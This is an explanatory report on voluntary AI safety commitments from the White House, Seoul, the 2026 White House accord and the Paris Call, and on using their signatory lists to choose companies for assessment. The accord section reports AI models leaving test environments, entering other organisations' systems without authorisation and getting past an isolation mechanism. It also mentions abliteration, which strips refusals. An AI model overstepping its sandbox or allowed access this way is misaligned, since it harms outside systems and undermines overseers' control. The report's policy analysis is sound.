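# Voluntary safety commitments by AI developers and their use in choosing which companies to assess

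## What are voluntary safety commitments, and how do assessments use them?

In AI policy, a voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company is not legally required to make and that carries no legal penalty of its own. Since 2023, governments have arranged several sets of these promises with companies that develop advanced AI. The best known are the White House commitments and the Seoul commitments. The White House commitments are eight promises that 16 companies made to the US government between July 2023 and July 2024. At an international summit in South Korea in May 2024, 16 companies accepted the Seoul commitments, which had 20 signatories by February 2025. Both sets cover testing models before release, protecting them from theft and telling the public what they can do.

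Researchers also use these commitments to assess how AI companies handle safety. A signed set of commitments gives them a list of companies and standards to judge those companies by. How useful it is depends a good deal on which companies signed.

A signatory is a company that the organising body names as having agreed to the text, so taking part in the talks is not enough. For example, the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) announced principles that grew out of a meeting convened by the British king. Contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the foundation did not announce a list of companies that had agreed to be held to the principles.

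### How a commitment differs from a law, a standard and a company policy

A voluntary commitment applies only to the companies that agree to it, whereas a law applies to every company that falls under its definitions, and companies that break it can face penalties. Examples of such laws are the European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, and California's SB 53, which sets transparency requirements on how developers manage severe risks and report incidents. The companies that signed the White House commitments said they intended to keep them until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

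The latest American example of a voluntary commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, name them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. CBS News' headline, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, is a fair description, because a court will not enforce a moral obligation. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quoted President Trump as telling reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other". In December the six companies set deadlines for themselves, including one of 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor. But the pledges remain voluntary, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors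 to ‘monitor model safety’*, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

A technical standard, written by a standards body, specifies how to do something in enough detail for someone else to check, while commitments mostly name the goal and leave the method open. The American National Standards Institute's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) noted that the first White House signatories had pledged to work with standards-setting bodies, which is a promise to help write standards rather than a standard. The signatories also promised ways, such as watermarking, for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images, and many of those that make such content do this by following specifications from C2PA, an industry coalition.

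Companies also make commitments in their own policies. The most important kind here is the safety framework, in which a company sets out how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The company writes the framework itself and can change it. Some developers began publishing frameworks in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Signatories to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. They all accepted the same text, but each then wrote its own rules under it. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework.

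These categories overlap. Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but the code is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act. Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice at a few companies, and SB 53 now attaches legal duties to them.

### Why governments asked for promises

The US government used voluntary commitments mainly because they were fast. In July 2023 it had neither an executive order nor a statute on advanced AI, and companies could start acting on a promise the same day. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the fact sheet for the first seven signatories, said that an executive order was in preparation and that the administration would pursue bipartisan legislation. Two months later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial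 Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action".

Officials were also worried about national security. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, notes that the July text singled out cybersecurity and biosecurity. Senior American officials had warned that attackers might use future models to plan cyberattacks, and that rivals such as China might try to steal model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. Two senators had proposed legislation to examine whether AI could help someone develop a bioweapon.

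There is also a more general case for voluntary measures. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) observes that they let companies try different ways of meeting a goal, pursue aims other than minimizing legal risk, and use one approach across countries with different legal systems. The last advantage mattered a lot at Seoul, where the first signatories included companies from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, which no single legislature governs.

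Few people at the time thought voluntary commitments would be enough. Paul Scharre, quoted in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called them a valuable first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations". Ee and O'Brien thought they could become either a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it. In the United States, the commitments have so far not led to lasting federal regulation. The executive order that followed was later rescinded, while the commitments were never withdrawn. After the September 2026 accord, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country would stick to self-regulation.

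At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024. Wang and colleagues list other ways to fall short: a company may say it takes part but change nothing, do only part of what it promised, or act in ways that outsiders can't verify. The White House set up no mechanism to monitor the commitments it obtained from companies, so any checking would have to be done by outsiders.

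### What an outside assessment is

In an assessment, an outside body judges a company's promises or practices, usually from public documents. The assessor lists indicators, each a single item on which a company can score, then checks the company's published documents to decide whether it meets each one. This method is older than the present AI industry. Ranking Digital Rights has used it since 2015 to score telecommunications and technology companies on their respect for users' rights.

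Assessing a company differs from testing a model, though the two are easy to confuse because both produce scores. A model evaluation gives an AI system standard tasks and records how it performs. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, looks for ways to make the system misbehave. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods of studying AI systems. A company assessment examines whether the developer ran such tests, whether it published the results, and what it has said it would do if they came out badly. A model could pass every test even if its developer had no plan for the next, more capable one, and a developer with a good plan on paper could still have a model that helps with things it should refuse.

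Assessors can read a company's website without the special access to a model that red-teaming can require, but this gives them a limited view of the company's internal work. When Wang and colleagues give a company a zero on an indicator, they mean that they found no sufficient public documentation, and the company may have done the work without saying so. It may not have promised to say so, since only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, obliges signatories to publish anything. An audit with access to staff and internal records could settle such cases, but Bengio and colleagues note that no standardised external audits of safety frameworks exist and that outside checks on whether companies follow them remain limited. For now, much of what outsiders can establish about a company's conduct comes from its own publications.

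### Three jobs for a commitment

An assessor can use a set of commitments to decide which companies to include. For example, Wang and colleagues assessed all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments and no others.

Voluntary commitments can also provide the standard for assessing the companies. The same study split the text of the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt, and scored every company on all of them.

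Alternatively, an assessment can treat the commitment as one indicator among many. For instance, a broad scorecard might give a company one point for signing at Seoul and divide the remaining points among measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

An assessor doesn't have to use voluntary commitments both to choose companies and to score them. In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues scored major AI companies against a draft of the EU AI Act, a standard that none of them had signed up to. METR, by contrast, has used the list of Seoul signatories to decide which companies to check. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page, which tracks published frameworks, at one point listed six signatories that had not yet published one.

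How an assessor uses the commitments affects what the results mean. If the assessor uses them both to choose companies and to judge them, the results show only whether those companies did what they said they would. Companies that never signed are irrelevant because they made no promise to break. If the assessor uses the commitments only to choose companies, then scores them on something else, readers will tend to take the average as a finding about AI developers in general, so the missing companies matter a great deal. Treating a signature as one scored indicator avoids this problem, because companies that did not sign can stay in the sample and lose the point. But a signature is weak evidence of conduct, and scoring it gives companies credit for a promise before anyone has checked whether they kept it.

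### Why start from the signatories?

The simplest reason to choose companies from the list of signatories is that the list is public. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is a web page with a dated record of changes, so readers can check whether a sample matches the list on a given day. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) learned from an update to the page on 7 February 2025 that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had joined.

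Starting from a commitment's signatories also means that the assessor doesn't choose the companies. If a researcher picks ten companies by hand, readers may suspect that the researcher chose ones that would look bad, or good. Using the signatories removes that suspicion, but someone in a government still decided which companies to approach, usually without publicly explaining why.

The most persuasive argument for using the commitments is probably that it is fair to the companies. A company can object, perhaps rightly, to a standard that an academic invented, but it is harder to object to a promise it made in public. The White House stressed in both fact sheets that the companies had "chosen to undertake" the commitments. However, Wang and colleagues found that the White House text gives no decidable criteria for when a company has done enough. The assessor had to supply them, and a company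 may fairly say that it never agreed to those criteria.

Choosing companies by their safety commitments also brings in small developers that a researcher choosing by revenue or market share would have passed over. The White House list includes Inflection and Stability AI alongside Amazon and Google, and the Seoul list includes Magic, a start-up that makes coding models.

However, companies choose whether to sign, so the signatories are neither a random sample of AI developers nor a complete set. A company that already did most of what a commitment required had little to lose by signing, while one that did none of it, or had no interest in pleasing the government concerned, had reason not to sign. Others may never have been invited. This suggests that signatories will look better than the industry as a whole. They could also look worse, since a commitment without penalties attracts companies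 that want the credit but don't plan to do the work.

Which companies sign a commitment depends heavily on the occasion, as two lists from the autumn of 2026 show. Six weeks after the White House accord, nine companies and nine heads of state or government signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the same text under a slightly different name, lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both commitments. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the one in Washington, and Microsoft signed only the one in Paris. An assessment of the Washington signatories would therefore have covered a largely different set of companies from an assessment of the Paris signatories.

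### Chronology of the main instruments

| Date | Instrument | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments, first round | White House |
| 12 September 2023 | White House commitments, second round | White House |
| 2023 | Canada's Voluntary Code of Conduct on advanced generative AI | Wang and colleagues |
| 2023 | G7 International Code of Conduct | Wang and colleagues |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | UK government |
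| July 2024 | White House commitments, third round | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2024 | AI Industry Alliance of China pledges | Bengio and colleagues |
| 7 February 2025 | Seoul commitments, additional signatories | UK government |
| 2025 | G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework | Bengio and colleagues |
| 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Bengio and colleagues |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Hiscott and Hendrycks |
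| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call for AI safety and security | Élysée |
| 4 December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence | Ditchley Foundation |

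## What do signatories of the White House and Seoul commitments promise?

Companies that signed the White House commitments promised eight kinds of safety work, from attacking their own models before release to supporting research on problems such as climate change. Ten months later, the first Seoul signatories made much the same eight promises and a harder one, that each company would set a risk limit in advance, publish it, and hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below that limit. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 mainly concerns who checks a company's safety controls.

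An assessor who uses these promises as a standard must be able to tell when a company has broken one. Each promise must therefore be specific enough that some conduct would clearly break it, and outsiders must be able to see that conduct. A deadline also helps, because without one a company can always reply that the work is under way. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify both the goal and what evidence would be enough to show it has been met, but few of the promises made so far include both.

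### Who made the White House commitments, and for which models?

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments stayed the same, but between the first and second rounds the White House changed the scope clause, which determines which models they cover.

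In July the clause covered generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Wang and colleagues reproduce its examples of that frontier, which were GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for image generation, DALL-E 2. The seven companies' promises therefore applied only to models not yet on the market.

In September the point of comparison became "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This better suited new signatories such as Palantir and Salesforce, which mainly sell software to businesses. A promise about the world's most powerful models would probably never have applied to them.

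If a company builds an image generator that is better than its own last one but weaker than DALL-E 2, the July wording does not cover the model, but the September wording commits the company to red-teaming it and reporting on it. However, the September wording would not cover a leading developer's new model if it were slightly weaker than that developer's best, even if it were stronger than anything the other signatories make.

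The meaning of "current" in the July clause is also unclear. If it means July 2023, the clause would soon have covered almost every serious new model, as developers overtook GPT-4. If it means the date of each release, the clause covers only models that surpass all their rivals. The models named in the clause suggest the fixed date, though they are only examples. An assessor has to choose a reading before deciding whether the clause applied to a particular model, which makes it harder to compare companies.

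### The promises on safety and security

The signatories promised that both their own staff and outsiders would red-team their models for risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber capabilities, autonomous control of other systems, and harm to society or national security. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies did not explain how the results would affect a decision to release a model, for example whether senior staff had to see them first. The companies also did not settle whether outside experts would test the final version or an earlier one that might still change. A company could therefore find a serious problem, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise. Outsiders would also struggle to prove a breach, because a company that publishes no red-teaming results may still have done some, and the companies agreed on no minimum amount.

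Companies also promised to use a forum or similar mechanism to share information with each other and with governments about safety problems, dangerous or unexpected capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Amazon and Meta joined later. Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's backing might ease worries that antitrust law limits this sort of cooperation.

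The forum's membership is public, but what its members tell each other is mostly private. A company outside the forum could still be sharing information informally. Wang and colleagues note that a company may lack the authority to disclose what it has shared with a government, so some silence may not be the company's choice.

The promise to protect model weights covers cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. It is almost impossible for outsiders to tell whether a company has broken this promise. A company might reasonably keep its defences secret, so one that has done nothing looks the same as one that has good security and doesn't talk about it. Even a theft of the weights would not prove that the company broke its promise, because good defences sometimes fail.

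This promise applies to proprietary and unreleased weights, and companies are to release weights "only when intended". Ee and O'Brien observed that the companies gave no details on how they would decide when to release weights. In practice, Meta had let users freely download and modify some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were more reluctant to do so and sometimes cited the risk of misuse. The wording allows both policies, so an assessor can't use it to fault a company for releasing its weights or for withholding them.

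The last security promise is to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. A company can set up bounties, contests or prizes, or add its AI systems to an existing bug bounty, which pays people for reporting security flaws. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has done this, because these programs need publicity to attract reports. If a careful search finds nothing, the company has probably not kept its promise.

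### The promises on public trust

The signatories promised to develop robust watermarking, or some other record of origin, for AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to develop tools that let people check whether a company's own system made a piece of content, and to work with other companies and standards bodies on a shared technical framework. Ee and O'Brien noticed that the White House announcement referred broadly to AI-generated content, while the detailed commitment covered only audio and visual material and so left out disinformation campaigns that rely on AI-written text.

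Outsiders can test much of the watermarking commitment by generating an image, checking it for a watermark and looking for the tool that detects it. Whether a watermark is "robust" is harder to judge, because the companies did not specify what it has to withstand. If cropping the picture or taking a screenshot removes the watermark, a critic could call that a breach, and the company could answer that it never promised the watermark would withstand those changes.

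Public reporting is the most detailed of the eight commitments and accounts for seven of the 30 indicators that Wang and colleagues drew from the text. Companies promise to report a model's capabilities, its limitations, and the uses for which it is and isn't suitable. They also promise to report their safety evaluations, the model's risks to society, and the adversarial testing used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy. If a company releases a model within the scope clause and reports nothing, it has broken the commitment, and anyone can see that. A thin report is harder to fault because the companies set no minimum level of detail.

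The two remaining promises are so broad that they would be hard to break. In one, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a product, and to advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. A company that dissolved its trust and safety team would fall short, but most large companies can cite some work on each of the other items.

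In one of the White House commitments, companies promise to support AI research on society's greatest challenges, such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats. They also promise to support training for students and workers and to help citizens understand the technology. A single grant or online course might be enough to keep these promises. An AI company would want to do much of this work anyway, to attract customers and improve its reputation.

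The White House promises that outsiders can check best are the bounty, the checking tool and the report, which have to be public to be of any use. Outsiders can check very little of the promises on weight security and information sharing, which arguably matter more for preventing a catastrophe because they concern theft of a dangerous model and warnings to others about it.

### How the Seoul signatories took over the White House list

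In their preamble, the Seoul signatories "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices" in frontier AI safety. The eight practices that follow match the eight White House commitments, in the same order.

| White House commitment | Version in the Seoul preamble |
|---|---|
| Internal and external red-teaming for a list of named risks | Internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" |
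| Share information with companies and governments | "Work toward information sharing" |
| Protect proprietary and unreleased model weights | Invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for the same weights |
| Set up bounties or extend existing ones | Give third parties incentives to find and report flaws |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images, offer checking tools, work on a shared framework | Develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images |
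| Report capabilities, limitations, suitable uses, safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing | Report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses |
| Research on societal risks, with privacy and child protection | Research on societal risks of frontier AI |
| Help with society's challenges, training and public understanding | Help with the world's greatest challenges |

As a result, companies that made no commitments to the White House in 2023, such as Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and xAI, have made a shorter and weaker version of the same promises. They promise only to "work toward" sharing information, which a company could do for years without sharing any. The promise on public reporting, the easiest of the eight to check, no longer lists safety evaluations, societal risks or adversarial testing, though the numbered commitments that follow partly make up for this.

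### What Seoul signatories publish and decide

The eight numbered commitments fall under three outcomes. Commitments I to V cover identifying and managing risks, VI covers accountability inside the company, and VII and VIII cover transparency to outsiders. All eight apply only to frontier AI, which the signatories define as general-purpose AI that can "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Unlike the July 2023 scope clause, this definition includes models that only equal the best. A company whose models are well behind the best therefore has no frontier AI, and could argue that the commitments don't yet require much of it.

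The Seoul signatories set a deadline for one promise. Each would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The first 16 companies had almost nine months, while the four that joined on 7 February 2025 had only days. Checking this promise leaves less room for dispute than checking any other in either set, because an outsider only has to see whether a company had a framework on its website by the deadline. Judging the framework's quality requires comparing it with the commitments that describe its contents.

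Under commitment I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' lives. The commitment requires an assessment before deployment, but only "as appropriate" before and during training. Companies should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, and how well safeguards reduce the risks of foreseeable use and misuse. They should also consider results from outside evaluators and governments "as appropriate". Outsiders can see whether a company published an assessment when it released a model, but a company that skipped one during training can say that none was appropriate.

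Under Commitment II, a company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and checks how close its models are to them. For instance, it might decide not to accept a model that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon unless safeguards reliably block such help. Thresholds may be based on what a model can do, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. The company should explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations.

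The company should also take advice on its thresholds from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate". The signatories define the home government as that of the country where the company is headquartered, which is China for Zhipu and the United Arab Emirates for G42. The thresholds should fit any relevant international agreements that government is party to.

Readers of a published framework can easily spot a threshold that is missing or too vague to use. The signatories accepted that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but they didn't specify who should be able to assess this. A threshold that only the company's own staff can test would seem to satisfy the wording. The signatories also didn't set a common level for thresholds, so two companies could choose very different ones for the same danger and both comply. A company would break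 no clear rule by setting its threshold so high that no model would ever reach it.

Companies then promise to explain how they will choose and apply measures to keep risks below the thresholds (commitment III). The commitment's examples are changing how a system behaves and putting strong security around unreleased weights. Since this is a promise to explain, an outsider can tell from the framework whether a company has kept it, but not whether the measures work. Commitment V is to keep investing in better risk assessment and safeguards. It specifies no amount, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would prove a breach.

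The commitments mostly use "will" for the main actions and "should" for the details. For example, a company "will" set thresholds, but these "should" come with an explanation and examples. An assessor can fairly mark down a company that publishes thresholds without examples, but the company can reasonably argue that it kept its word.

### When does a company have to stop?

Seoul Commitment IV is the strictest promise in either set. Companies promise to set out what they will do if a model's risk reaches a threshold, and to continue developing or deploying the model only if they judge that safeguards would keep the risk below that threshold. "In the extreme", they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can do this. The White House commitments contain no similar promise, so a company could keep all eight and still release a model that its own red team considered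 dangerous.

To show that a company had broken this promise, an outsider would have to establish that the model's risks reached the threshold, that the safeguards did not bring them back below it, and that the company kept developing the model or released it anyway. Outsiders can see a model's release but usually not its development, so a company could break the "not develop" half of the promise for months without anyone outside knowing. The company also estimates the remaining risk itself, often from tests it designed. The clearest breach would be if a company published results showing its model over the threshold, described no adequate safeguards and released it anyway, but a company with something to hide is unlikely to publish such results.

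The signatories agreed that, because the science is developing, their approaches to meeting the three outcomes "may evolve in the future", provided that they publish updates with their reasons. This lets a company adopt better tests, as it ought to, since in 2024 nobody knew how best to measure whether a model could help with a biological attack. But a company whose new model is about to cross a threshold could also use the clause to raise the threshold, publish its reasons and release the model.

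Whether this would break the Seoul commitments depends on what counts as an "approach". The clause covers approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which include both the thresholds and the promise to stop, so on a generous reading a company may change either. On a stricter reading, a company may change its methods but must still achieve the outcomes, the first of which is that it effectively identifies, assesses and manages risks. A company that raised a threshold only because its model had reached it would struggle to show that it was managing risks effectively. The stricter reading seems to fit the purpose of the commitments better, but no court or regulator will decide between the two.

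Outsiders can at least check whether a company has met its duty to give reasons. Anyone who keeps copies of a framework can compare versions, and weakening a threshold without announcing it is a plain breach. If the company gives reasons, however poor, critics can only argue about whether they are good.

### Accountability and transparency, with exceptions

Commitment VI is to adhere to the first five, with internal governance, assigned roles and enough resources to do so. Outsiders can see whether a framework names the people or committees responsible, but not whether those people or committees have enough staff or whether anyone listens to them.

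In commitment VII, the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they are carrying out the other commitments. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or would "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Both exceptions have good uses. A detailed account of how a model failed a biology test could help an attacker, and no company will publish its training methods for rivals to copy. But each company weighs its own commercial interest against the benefit to society, and outsiders can't check its judgment without seeing what it withheld. It is therefore hard to tell whether a company that publishes only some information has broken the commitment, although publishing nothing would be a breach.

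Companies should still, "as appropriate", give trusted actors such as their home governments the details they can't publish. This could make up for much of what the public doesn't see, if a government asks for the information and has people who can understand it. Outsiders would usually not know whether this had happened.

Under Commitment VIII, companies promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the company's risks, the adequacy of its framework and whether the company follows it. A company with no outside checks can keep this promise by saying so, which gives an assessor an admission on the record, but it breaks the promise if it says nothing.

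The eight Seoul commitments use the phrase "as appropriate" four times. One use qualifies the assessment of risks before and during training. The other three qualify possible outside involvement: the use of evaluation results, including external ones, government advice on thresholds, and the sharing of confidential details. These three qualifiers, along with the phrase "if at all", make the signatories' commitment to outside scrutiny weaker than their commitment to document their own practices.

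### The White House accord of September 2026

News reports give this document two names. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both names refer to the same document, since TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) uses the "Joint Commitment" name but links to the same post by President Trump as Hiscott and Hendrycks, who report that he published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House Accord is the better name to use, and the "Joint Commitment" name is probably a subtitle.

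"Super intelligence" here means AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The document has about one page of text and a page of signatures. Trump signed it, along with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026).

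The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and audits", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes. The bottom layer is a set of internal controls, in which companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. This monitoring takes place during both training and deployment, and covers areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls are also meant to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino connects this clause with recent incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models left a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed models reaching beyond their test environments.

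The other three layers check the controls. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that any problems are fixed. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are operating as intended. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the fixes. Its members are the company's own directors, so it is different from the ten-person AI safety committee that, according to Deutscher, the White House was considering at the time.

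Reports differ on how strong the promise is. webindia123 says the document "mandates" the layers, Mascellino says companies "should" implement them, and Deutscher calls them recommendations. The signatories close by saying that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires it, which makes it a voluntary promise rather than advice. They added that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and agreed to meet regularly to set standards as models improve.

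The companies committed to using an outside auditor. This goes further than the Seoul text, which lets a company report that it involves no outsiders. But the auditor assesses only whether the controls operate as intended. If a company plans to check for dangerous biology skills with an easy test and runs it every time, an auditor could approve the process without asking whether the test is adequate.

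TechSpot noted as further weaknesses that the companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and don't have to publish the findings. Trump's remarks don't suggest that he expects much from outside scrutiny. According to Duball, he told reporters that the models are so complex that it is very hard for somebody to come and get into them. The third layer requires an auditor to do roughly that.

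None of the four layers includes a threshold or a promise to stop. Companies promise to fix problems, but the accord leaves open what happens if they can't. All six had already agreed at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model in that situation, and nothing in the accord cancels that promise. It is safest to treat the accord's promise about who checks as an addition to the Seoul promise about when to stop.

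It is unclear how much the companies had to change, since Deutscher reports that they had already adopted several of the practices. Deutscher adds that these practices do not always work. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had got past an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who also signed, said much the same. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump who did not sign, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that he considered the job done.

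An outsider could find out whether a company has an auditor and a board committee if the company names them. The internal controls and the internal team are as hard to observe as weight security was in 2023. The hacking clause, by contrast, describes a result. If a signatory's model breaks into someone else's computers, the victim may find out even if the company doesn't disclose it. The company could still reply that it promised only to have controls aimed at preventing this, and that it had them.

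### Which companies signed which commitments?

The table combines the three lists. For Seoul, the first 16 names come from the announcement by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, and MLex identified the four from February 2025.

| Company | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01.AI | – | February 2025 | – |
| Adobe | September 2023 | – | – |
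| Amazon | July 2023 | May 2024 | – |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | May 2024 | Signed |
| Apple | July 2024 | – | – |
| Cohere | September 2023 | May 2024 | – |
| G42 | – | May 2024 | – |
| Google | July 2023 | May 2024 | Signed |
| IBM | September 2023 | May 2024 | – |
| Inflection AI | July 2023 | May 2024 | – |
| Magic | – | February 2025 | – |
| Meta | July 2023 | May 2024 | Signed |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | May 2024 | – |
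| MiniMax | – | February 2025 | – |
| Mistral AI | – | May 2024 | – |
| Naver | – | May 2024 | – |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | February 2025 | Signed |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | May 2024 | Signed |
| Palantir | September 2023 | – | – |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | – | – |
| Samsung Electronics | – | May 2024 | – |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | – | – |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | – | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | – | May 2024 | – |
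| xAI | – | May 2024 | Signed |
| Zhipu.ai | – | May 2024 | – |

Of these 26 companies, ten made both the White House and the Seoul commitments, and five of those ten also signed the 2026 accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed only the White House commitments, so they did not make the Seoul promises to set a threshold and to stop at it. Every company that signed the 2026 accord had already signed at Seoul. Amazon and Microsoft made both earlier sets of commitments but did not sign the accord, which includes a promise to hire an outside auditor.

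## How do other codes and pledges differ in what they bind companies to?

A company that breaks a White House or Seoul commitment risks little more than its reputation. Other instruments differ in whether companies sign them and what legal effect they have. The Dumfries House Principles may have no signatories. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice can use it to show a regulator that they are obeying the law. California can penalise large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, even if they never signed anything.

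### The Paris Call and its off switch

The companies that signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026 committed to having fail-safes that can restrict, pause or stop the model operations "within their control", including for models that are still in training or that only staff use. At Seoul, companies promised to hold back a model whose risks they could not contain, but they did not specifically promise to build a way to switch it off. A working fail-safe would be most useful before release, when nobody outside the company can intervene.

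However, the companies did not agree on when they would use the shutdown mechanism, so a company that builds one and does not use it in an emergency has still kept its word. The phrase "within their control" also excludes copies of a model that other people have downloaded, which matters for signatories such as Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs because they release the weights of some of their models. On downloaded copies, developers only "acknowledge the risk" of abliteration, a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and the importance of addressing it.

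Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test its models could argue that this wording doesn't require it to start.

In the strictest passage of the text that the Government of the Netherlands published, all the signatories commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. Where the authorities have recognised no standards, a company has nothing to comply with. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Outsiders could easily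 check whether the repository exists, but the signatories set no date for creating it and put nobody in charge of it.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth. It also notes that the declaration contains no shared risk limits. The objection seems right, since nobody is responsible for checking the companies and the declaration contains no penalties. The best defence of the declaration is that much of it is a plan for later work. The signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models, shared technical standards, and rapid alerts about serious incidents. If they build these, future promises could be much easier to check.

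Deadlines would also help, though they are weak without penalties. The six signatories of the White House accord have now set several. Besides hiring an auditor, each is to form an internal safety team and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, Stan reports. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unknown whether a company that misses these dates will face any repercussions.

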